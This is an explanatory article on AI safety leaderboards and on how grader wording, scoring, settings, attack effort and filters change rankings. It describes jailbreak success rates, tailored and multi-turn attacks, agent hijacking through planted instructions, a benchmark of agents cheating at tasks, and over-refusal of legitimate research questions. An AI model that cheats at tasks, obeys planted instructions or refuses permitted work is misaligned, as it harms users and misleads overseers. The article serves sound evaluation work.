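# How procurement officers, insurers and journalists rely on fragile AI safety rankings

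## What is an AI safety ranking, and who publishes them?

An AI safety ranking compares the safety of AI models, products or companies by ordering, scoring or grading them. Most rankings cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and most are based on a test in which someone sends a model a set of dangerous requests and counts how often it helps. A few are based instead on the judgment of experts who read what a company has disclosed about itself. Nonprofits, university groups and firms that sell testing or security services publish these rankings, and their intended readers include procurement officers, companies choosing a vendor, legislators and the press.

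Public AI safety rankings are recent. A Stanford group started a safety leaderboard in late 2024, running five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) on 24 models. In *HELM Safety*, the group (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluators of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. A month after the Stanford launch, MLCommons, an industry consortium that already published AI performance benchmarks, released safety grades for chatbots under the name AILuminate. The most recent notable ranking dates from 1 December 2026.

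### What gets ranked

Publishers use "safety" to mean three different things. The first is how a model behaves, such as how often it refuses to help with a weapon or how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The second is how a company behaves, including whether it tests models before release, protects employees who report problems, and has a plan for systems more capable than today's. The third is how well a deployed product is controlled. The product is the model plus whatever its operator has added, such as a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user writes anything), filters, and limits on which files and tools it can reach. Certification schemes such as AIUC-1 examine these products one at a time, but public league tables mostly do not examine them.

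A high place on one list is a poor guide to a developer's place on the others. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B 93.18 points for resistance to common attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 90.56. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had graded the companies, giving Alibaba Cloud a D- and OpenAI a C. Both publishers can be right, because F5 tested Alibaba's model, while the Index graded the company, which has published no safety framework. Google DeepMind's results are roughly the reverse. It came third of nine on conduct, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two models that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, broke for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

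Conduct and behaviour are somewhat related, though. Anthropic led both the institute's list and F5's main table, and xAI, which got an F from the institute, makes the model that FAR.AI found cheapest to break. Part of the overlap arises because four of the institute's 37 indicators are model benchmarks that other groups run.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* provides the clearest example, though an old one, of the gap between a model and a product. The same model, Mistral Large, earned a "Fair" when testers called it directly and a "Good" when they added output moderation, a filter that screens answers before the user sees them. A buyer whose vendor leaves the filter off gets the Fair system. Grades for chat answers also don't cover the risk of connecting even the Good system to payroll.

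### How a ranking is made

A publisher that ranks models by how they handle dangerous requests must first decide which harms count. Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), restricted its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. MLCommons tests twelve categories, including defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. A model can therefore do well on one list and poorly on the other without any inconsistency.

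The next step is to write the requests. FAR.AI used 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A language model drafted them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). For the more technical half, FAR.AI also hired outside experts, two per request, to judge whether it made scientific sense and whether anyone could have an innocent reason for asking it. The experts agreed less often in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

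Many publishers add harmless requests to check for overcaution. The 450 prompts in the Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* listing pair questions that only sound dangerous with ones that are. Publishers also choose whether to make their requests public, which lets outsiders inspect them but also lets developers train on them. MLCommons splits its 24,000 prompts per language evenly between a public practice set and a private official one, while Gray Swan keeps all the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private.

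Next, the publisher chooses which models to test and how to access each one. Testers can use the developer's own online service, called the first-party endpoint, which may add filters that the model itself lacks. If a model is open-weight, so that anyone can download its parameters, testers can also run it themselves. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through first-party endpoints but runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This difference can affect how the models rank.

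The testers then send the requests and store the answers. They may ask plainly, or they may try to defeat the model's safeguards, and the two procedures yield different fractions:

- harmful-response rate = answers that the grader counts as harmful ÷ test requests
- attack success rate = attempts that defeat the safeguards ÷ all deliberate attempts

Testers might give a model 200 harmful requests without trying to get past its safeguards. If the grader counts 6 of the answers as harmful, the harmful-response rate is 6/200, or 3%. The testers might then make five deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards on each request. If 80 of these 1,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. But if those 80 successes fall on 50 different requests, a publisher who counts the requests with at least one success would report 50/200, or 25%.

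Real figures vary in the same way. In competition totals that Gray Swan publishes, 2.8% of about 5.7 million attempts broke a model (157,308), but 26% of the 4,508 participants managed at least one break (1,179). A reader who sees only "HarmBench score" also cannot tell which of two procedures produced it. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes in *HarmBench* that Stanford's leaderboard puts the benchmark's 400 requests to models directly, whereas the original evaluation wraps them in 16 attack methods and uses a different grader.

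An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually does the grading. FAR.AI used three automated graders and counted an attack as successful only when all three agreed. Timm and colleagues then compared the results with human labels on 600 answers and found that they matched on 89.0%. The graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers.

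Errors like these affect models' scores differently even when the error rates are the same for every model. At the same error rates, a model that truly gave way in 50% of attempts would score about 39%, because missed failures would outnumber false alarms. A model that truly gave way in 1% would score about 3%, because nearly all its answers could be false alarms. The two models would keep their order, but the gap between them would shrink from 49 percentage points to about 36. The actual error rates varied somewhat by model, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 3% for the others.

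The publisher must still turn many rates into one number. Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score highest on refusals alone. It takes a weighted mean, with more weight on refusals because of the nature of the harms covered. The choice of weight can change which model ranks first. For example, a hypothetical model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 95%. B wins by 92.8 to 91.0 if refusals get three quarters of the weight, but A wins by 95.2 to 92.3 if they get nine tenths.

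MLCommons grades each system against a reference instead of giving it a weighted score. The reference is a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gave violating answers 2% of the time, a system would be Very Good below 1%, Good between 1% and 3%, Fair above 3% and Poor above 6%. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, which is under 0.1%. So a vendor's grade could fall when MLCommons updates the reference, even if the vendor's system hasn't changed.

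The last step in making a ranking is sorting the scores. Part of the problem is that this is easy to do even when the differences between scores are smaller than the error. MLCommons warns of "substantial uncertainty" in its own results from prompt sampling, grader mistakes, and models that answer the same prompt differently on different tries.

### The current publishers

Three of the six main publishers are companies. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models on quality, price and speed, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help "users and decision-makers" choose a model. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The firm also released a list of enterprise risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organizations. Most of these sell AI models, data or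 security products, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Scale, HiddenLayer and Gray Swan, which has its own ranking. The index started from the harms that most concerned industry partners. This is a sensible way to find out what corporate customers worry about, but it means that vendors helped define the measure of safety that buyers will use to compare them.

Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, covering both how agents behave and how people could misuse them. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats at an ordinary task. In the mid-November 2026 reports, single misuse attempts involving chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The site offers press kits with charts and a ready-made citation.

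Gray Swan also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises independent findings that those developers can cite in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Gray Swan also sells runtime security to enterprises, according to F4 Fund, an investment firm. The company has published an independence policy. Readers should still know about the commercial tie, though it doesn't prove bias.

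F5, which sells security products, produces its monthly tables for enterprises using its own testing product. Its CASI score covers common attacks on a model, and its ARS score covers multi-step attacks on agents. The two scores can rank models differently. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini came first on ARS and seventh on CASI. The tables also list capability and cost figures beside each score, which suits buyers with a budget. The tables need careful reading. The August CASI table places Claude Opus 5, with 94.68 points, above Claude Sonnet 5, with 97.62. The CASI tables for February and April 2026 match to the second decimal in every row, which looks like a copying error.

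FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is narrower than any of these and easier to interpret. It covers four models and estimates what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's tools to find a reusable, or "universal", way past the safeguards, meaning one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues put the average cost at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. The leaderboard therefore separates two strong models from two weak ones but does not show which of the strong pair is stronger. FAR.AI describes the result as a floor, because a model that fails lacks defences its peers already use, but passing does not certify that a model is safe. It proposes the floor as a possible requirement in public procurement.

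MLCommons built AILuminate with researchers and industry experts, and lists purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers among the benchmark's users. AILuminate covers only single questions and answers, and the grades published with model names are for 2024 systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLCommons later drafted a benchmark for resistance to attack and tested 39 systems with it. None did better under attack than on plain requests. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so the results do not help buyers choose between vendors.

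The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside volunteer experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

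| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
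| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A hundredth of a point separates fifth place from sixth. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether they agreed. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Some indicators reflect the institute's priorities more than a typical customer's. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, judged the index more useful for assessing how a vendor governs itself than for ranking products, which seems right.

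### The case for rankings

Without rankings, a buyer has only what developers publish about their own models, and those accounts are hard to compare. FAR.AI points out that developers usually measure a new model against their own previous one, which shows improvement but not whether a competitor's model is harder to break. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers on a platform in China, similarly complains in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that self-assessments follow no common standard and that nobody independent checks them. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, told insideHPC in *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies were building AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". A common test with known flaws is still better than several private tests that can't be compared, provided the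 buyer knows what the common test measures.

The other argument for grading companies is that it puts pressure on them. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create "reputational pressure" against the commercial incentive to cut corners, and newspapers have covered them widely. The effect is hard to find in the grades themselves. Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, Meta rose, three stayed the same, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey. Grades might have fallen further without the index, and seven months is a short time to judge by. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks in that period, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the European Union, so legislation may explain the change.

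## How much does a ranking change when the test is set up differently?

Changing the test setup affects scores a great deal and ranks less. In studies from 2026, rewording the grader's instructions or using another benchmark's scoring rules moved some models' harmful-response rates by more than 20 percentage points. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but models in the middle often swapped. Rankings changed most when testers changed what they were testing, for instance by switching filters on, or changed what attackers could do.

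A test's configuration is everything the tester fixes before running it: the model version, settings, system prompt, filters, access route, questions, attack effort and grader. A result is configuration-sensitive if another reasonable configuration would change it materially. A rank reversal occurs when such a change swaps the order of two models.

### The grader

An LLM judge follows written instructions, and most publishers treat their wording as a minor detail. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the wording matters. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, graded every answer under 12 different sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour requested. They varied in whether the judge had to split each answer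 into separate claims or give one overall verdict, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations that differed only in phrasing.

The phrasing mattered more than the design. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 20.3% when the prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", although few people would guess that these instructions differ in strictness.

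| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing over 12 wordings (points) | Largest swing from phrasing alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Swings this large make it unsafe to compare rates from two different reports. DeepSeek V3 did worse than Kimi K2.5 under all 12 wordings, but a buyer who took DeepSeek's rate from a lenient test (13.3%) and Kimi's from a strict one (17.7%) would wrongly conclude that Kimi did worse. Such swings can also change whether a model clears a fixed pass mark.

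The order of the models was much steadier than their rates. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for a ranking and its exact reverse. Six models form 15 pairs, so two rankings that order one pair differently have a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Zhang's average across the 12 wordings was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96, so a typical change of wording reversed slightly less than one of the 15 pairs. The order changed little because a strict wording raised most models' rates together.

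The reversals were concentrated in a few pairs of models. To find the reversals, Zhang randomly redrew the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted the redraws in which changing the wording changed which model ranked as safer.

| Pair | Redraws in which the wordings disagreed |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
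| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 11.7% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 1.0% or less |

The 83.6% is the share of redraws in which at least one of the 12 wordings disagreed with the rest about GLM-5 and Sonnet, not the chance that a new wording would reverse their order. In the original data, Sonnet looked safer under nine wordings, GLM-5 under two, and they tied under one. But a large lead under one wording did not rule out a reversal under another. Sonnet was ahead by 7.2 points under one wording and behind by 1.8 under another.

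DeepSeek V3 came last every time. Zhang also calls MiniMax M2's first place stable, but this is only partly right, because the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 depended on the wording in half of the redraws.

Most of the change came from the copyright items, which are requests for things like song lyrics. The harmful-response rate on them moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Because copyright items make up 100 of the 400 items in HarmBench, they account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate moved. A buyer who worries about weapons or fraud could reasonably ask for the score without the copyright items.

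Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was right. It also used only one benchmark and one answer per request, and the judge was one of the six models under test. In a supplementary run with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, which means that about two of the fifteen pairs of models switched order. The drop probably overstates the effect of changing the judge, because each judge used different wordings. GLM-5, which flagged the most answers, used the wordings that had also been strictest when Sonnet was the judge.

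*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), an audit accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, used 6,642 human labels to check how often automated judges are wrong. The researchers attacked four open-weight models using 100 HarmBench requests and had an automated judge pick out the answers it considered harmful. People who read those answers found 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average these were right only slightly more often than chance.

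A bigger problem for rankings is that the judge's accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers. On plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from Gemma 27B. Errors at the same rate for every model only shrink the gaps between their scores, but errors at different rates can also change the models' order.

Using several judges did not solve this, because on some requests the judges nearly all agreed with each other but disagreed with the humans. So FAR.AI's rule that three graders must agree would not be very reassuring on its own. FAR.AI's check against human labels is better evidence.

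However, Schwinn and colleagues got the coin-flip result by labelling only answers that a judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals. Refusals are common in most tests and easy to grade, so accuracy on a whole test would be higher. The result is also limited to small tested models and specialised judge models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers partly remedied the problem by keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%.

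### The questions and the unclear answers

A benchmark combines a set of requests with a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling an answer unsafe. To separate the two, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) paired the requests from each of five benchmarks with the scorer from each, and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open-weight models. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers, which is a reason to expect them to agree.

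The five scorers often disagreed about whether the same answer was unsafe. When they graded answers to requests from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% as unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, whereas the scorer that gave 12%, from JailbreakBench, does so only if the answer contains specific harmful detail.

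Changing the scorer generally affected results more than changing the requests. The typical spread (the median standard deviation) was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 across request sets. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the pattern suggestive.

They then ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because its scores barely differed between models. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest. Two models that their makers had altered to remove refusals always ranked among the four least safe. Rankings varied most for models that had been trained further for a specialist field. One finance model, from WiroAI, spanned nine of the 13 rank positions. A medical model, Meditron3, and another finance model each spanned six. The rankings were therefore least dependable for models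 that banks and hospitals are likely to use, and these are among the buyers with the most at stake.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured agreement with a rank correlation, which, like tau, has a maximum of 1. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on adult content (0.85) and fraud (0.84), but agreed much less on hate, harassment and violence (0.39), political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). Someone choosing a model for how it handles privacy would therefore get a ranking that depends heavily on the benchmark. Many of the disputed answers were borderline, such as a refusal followed by an explanation of the topic. The category results are exploratory, and the study does not separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions.

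The format of the questions also matters. Gringras (2026), in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave five leading models the same items from BBQ, a test of social bias, in two forms. Their answers were safe 83.0% of the time when they chose from listed options and 99.2% of the time when they answered in their own words. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 8.4 points to under 2.5, leaving little difference to rank them by. The same change raised the safe rate from 33.7% to 53.3% on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 9.2 points, which is evidence against lenient grading of free answers as the explanation for the higher safe rates.

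Gringras also found that the order of the models reversed from one safety benchmark to another, and estimated how reliably a combined score would separate them. The estimate was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% interval runs up to 0.752, so six models and four benchmarks were too few to settle the question. Accurate benchmarks can also rank models differently because they measure different things. A model can do well on bias and badly on sycophancy, in which case a buyer would want both scores instead of an average.

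A publisher must also decide how to score answers that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe. Stanford's safety leaderboard gives them half a point. Suppose model A gives 40 safe answers, 50 unclear ones and 10 harmful ones, while model B gives 60 safe, 5 unclear and 35 harmful. With a full point for each safe answer and none for harmful ones, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If unclear answers earned no points, B would lead by 60 to 40.

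| Treatment of unclear answers | Model A | Model B | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 65.0% | 62.5% | A |
| Counted as harmful | 40.0% | 60.0% | B |
| Counted as safe | 90.0% | 65.0% | A |
| Left out | 80.0% | 63.2% | A |

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) measured how much rankings change when unclear answers are counted differently. They used real answers from 26 small models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, and for 16 of these they compared two judges in detail, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On HarmBench, GPT-4o called 55% of the answers unclear, and a model's rank moved by an average of 7.44 places depending on how the researchers counted them. With Llama as the judge, the average was 4.50 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, GPT-4o called only 6% of the answers unclear, and ranks moved by an average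 of 0.75 places.

The two judges rarely gave opposite grades. On HarmBench, one called an answer safe and the other called it harmful only 4% of the time. In 21% of cases, just one of them called the answer unclear. Unclear grades were more common for incoherent or off-topic answers, so a weak model can get half marks for safety when its answers make no sense. This is mainly a problem for small models. On one of the other benchmarks, Shaik and colleagues found far fewer unclear answers from models with 7 billion parameters or more. It probably matters less to buyers comparing the leading hosted models than to buyers choosing a model to run on a phone.

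### The test software and its settings

In late 2024, government testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same maths test on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got three different results. Gringras recounts that the bodies debugged the test together and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. The test had right and wrong answers, so it should have been easier to reproduce than a safety test.

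*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) is the most systematic study of such settings. It tested three open-weight models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks and varied four settings: the prompt template, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. One scoring method uses the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. Every setting value came from existing benchmarks, standard software or published research. The full grid has 612 cells, each combining one model, one benchmark and one group of settings.

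For each pair of models, the researchers counted the configurations that ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. The maximum is half, and at that point the test can't show which model is safer. The table gives the least stable pair on each benchmark and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations against the majority | Orderings seen, out of 6 |
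|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 23 of 48 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 17 of 48 | 5 |
| XSTest | Excessive refusal | 14 of 48 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore produce any ranking of the three models just by choosing the settings. Excluding the setting that made answers most random still left five of the six possible rankings.

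Some of the disagreement came from mixing the two scoring methods, which measure different things. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that compared probabilities ranked the models in the same order. But the configurations that scored written answers disagreed with each other, with 13 of 36 going against the majority on the least stable pair of models.

Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three widely used testing packages with nominally the same setup. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages scored different text. One scored the full text of each option, another the question and option joined together, and the third only the letters A to D. A reader could not have learned this from the benchmark's name and the listed settings.

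Other choices mattered less. When the researchers dropped a random fifth of the TruthfulQA questions, scores typically changed by about 1.5 points and the models kept the same order, apart from one tie. The order also stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons when they ran the models at higher numerical precision.

Li and colleagues show that reversals occur within the range of normal setup choices, and they offer a template for disclosing those choices. Their results do not measure how often published rankings fail. The three models are close in size and ability, which makes reversals likely. The models ran in a compressed form meant for consumer hardware, and none of the five benchmarks tests resistance to attack. Li and colleagues also chose the range of settings by hand and do not claim that it represents common practice.

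### The effort behind an attack

An attacker can stop after one message or continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared these two approaches on behalf of Cisco, which sells AI security products. They tested 15 proprietary models, each with 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in longer conversations where the attacker could adapt. The table shows the eight models whose two attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-prompt rate.

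| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Place among these nine, single prompt | Place among these nine, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 5 | 7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 6 | 1 |
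| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 7 | 9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 8 | 5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 9 | 6 |

Of the 36 pairs of models in the table, 13 reverse order, which gives a tau of (23 − 13)/36, or 0.28. Tau would probably be higher for all 15 models, since the table over-represents models that moved a lot. Even so, this reordering differs in kind from what Zhang found by rewording a judge's instructions. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models, despite failing a third of the single prompts.

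Not every reversal in the table is meaningful. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 differ by 1.2 points in conversation, but with 466 attacks the margin of error on each rate is about 4 points. The true margin is wider because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within the same conversation are not independent.

All three Nova models resisted conversations better than single prompts, which is also odd, since an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't. This is probably because the two sets of attacks differed in difficulty as well as length. Conley and Chang selected prompts partly for their past success, and they did not recheck the labels that recorded whether each attack had worked. The comparison therefore shows that two plausible security tests can rank the same models very differently, but not how much of the difference comes from using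 conversations instead of single prompts.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts testers make. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), its staff tested whether instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads could make it act against its user. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25.

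The average rose only to 80% because the tasks varied in difficulty, and some attacks seldom worked however often the testers tried. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed.

Changing the number of attempts per request can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails on 1% of attempts, at random, while model B always fails on the same 5% of requests and never on the others. With one attempt per request, A looks safer. With 25 attempts, A fails at least once on 22% of requests (1 − 0.99²⁵), while B still fails on 5%. A ranking based on single attempts would therefore suit a buyer who worries about accidents better than it would suit a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

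CAISI also found that tailoring attacks to the model mattered more than repeating them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A ranking that uses a fixed set of attacks may therefore favour new models, because nobody designed the attacks for them. CAISI tested only this model, which is now old, so its results show how much tailoring changed a score, but not how much it would change a ranking.

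### The model or the service around it

Some of the largest changes come from settings that a customer or developer chooses. In Conley and Chang's test, Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation rate of 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with reasoning on, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. It did worse than Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning off but much better than it with reasoning on. A table that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would mislead customers who use the setting that wasn't tested.

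Companies also place models inside scaffolds, programs that divide a job into steps and call the model for each one. Gringras tested six models with and without three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a task among several calls and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that loss occurred because the scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the question.

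Individual models' scores changed more than the averages did. On the sycophancy test, the task-splitting scaffold reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2. Gringras did the work as a public health student at Harvard and wrote it up formally as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). He built the test software with help from Opus, which also scored best, but the main conclusions held when he left Opus out.

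Filters can change a model's rank even more. The clearest example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on its R1 model, which reports R1's safety with and without the external risk controls on the company's official service. Those controls match users' messages against a keyword list and send suspicious exchanges to another model for review. The table leaves out DeepSeek's V3 model. It includes both HarmBench scores, where higher is safer, and unsafe-answer rates on DeepSeek's in-house questions, where lower is safer.

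| System | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk controls | 89.3% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without risk controls | 35.0% | 25.2% | 85.9% |

R1 ranks first in every column with its controls and last in every column without them. Which result is useful depends on how someone gets the model. DeepSeek's official service includes the controls, but a company that downloads the model gets none unless it builds its own, as DeepSeek recommends. The controls also have a drawback, since the protected service refused 27.3% of the plain questions and 87.3% of those under attack.

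DeepSeek tested its rivals with their makers' controls in place, so the fair comparison is with R1 when its own protections are on. It blamed R1's weak HarmBench result largely on copyright, because the model supplied song lyrics on request. DeepSeek also used GPT-4o as the grader after finding HarmBench's usual, smaller model unreliable, so these scores should not be compared with HarmBench scores from elsewhere.

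The same issue affects the newest ranking, because Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without filters but tests proprietary ones through their developers' own services. Its stated aim is to simulate how a motivated actor could approach each model. This setup suits a ranking about misuse, since a criminal can download an open-weight model and skip the filters. But if a company plans to run an open-weight model behind a filter, the index will probably understate the safety of its system. Judging by R1's HarmBench score, the error could exceed 50 points.

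The index may also overstate the safety of a proprietary model for customers who access it without the developer's filters. When the index compares a proprietary model with an open-weight one, the final scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' behaviour and how much from the filters. Comparisons among open-weight models don't have this problem.

Some evidence suggests that the service used to access a model can matter more than the model itself. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 leading models on identical biology research prompts, found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models refused far more often than others, and 99.8% of their strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. The paper attributes the difference to the access route rather than the model's parameters. A high refusal rate is not simply a good score, because refusing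 a biologist's legitimate question is not a safety success.

### What stays the same

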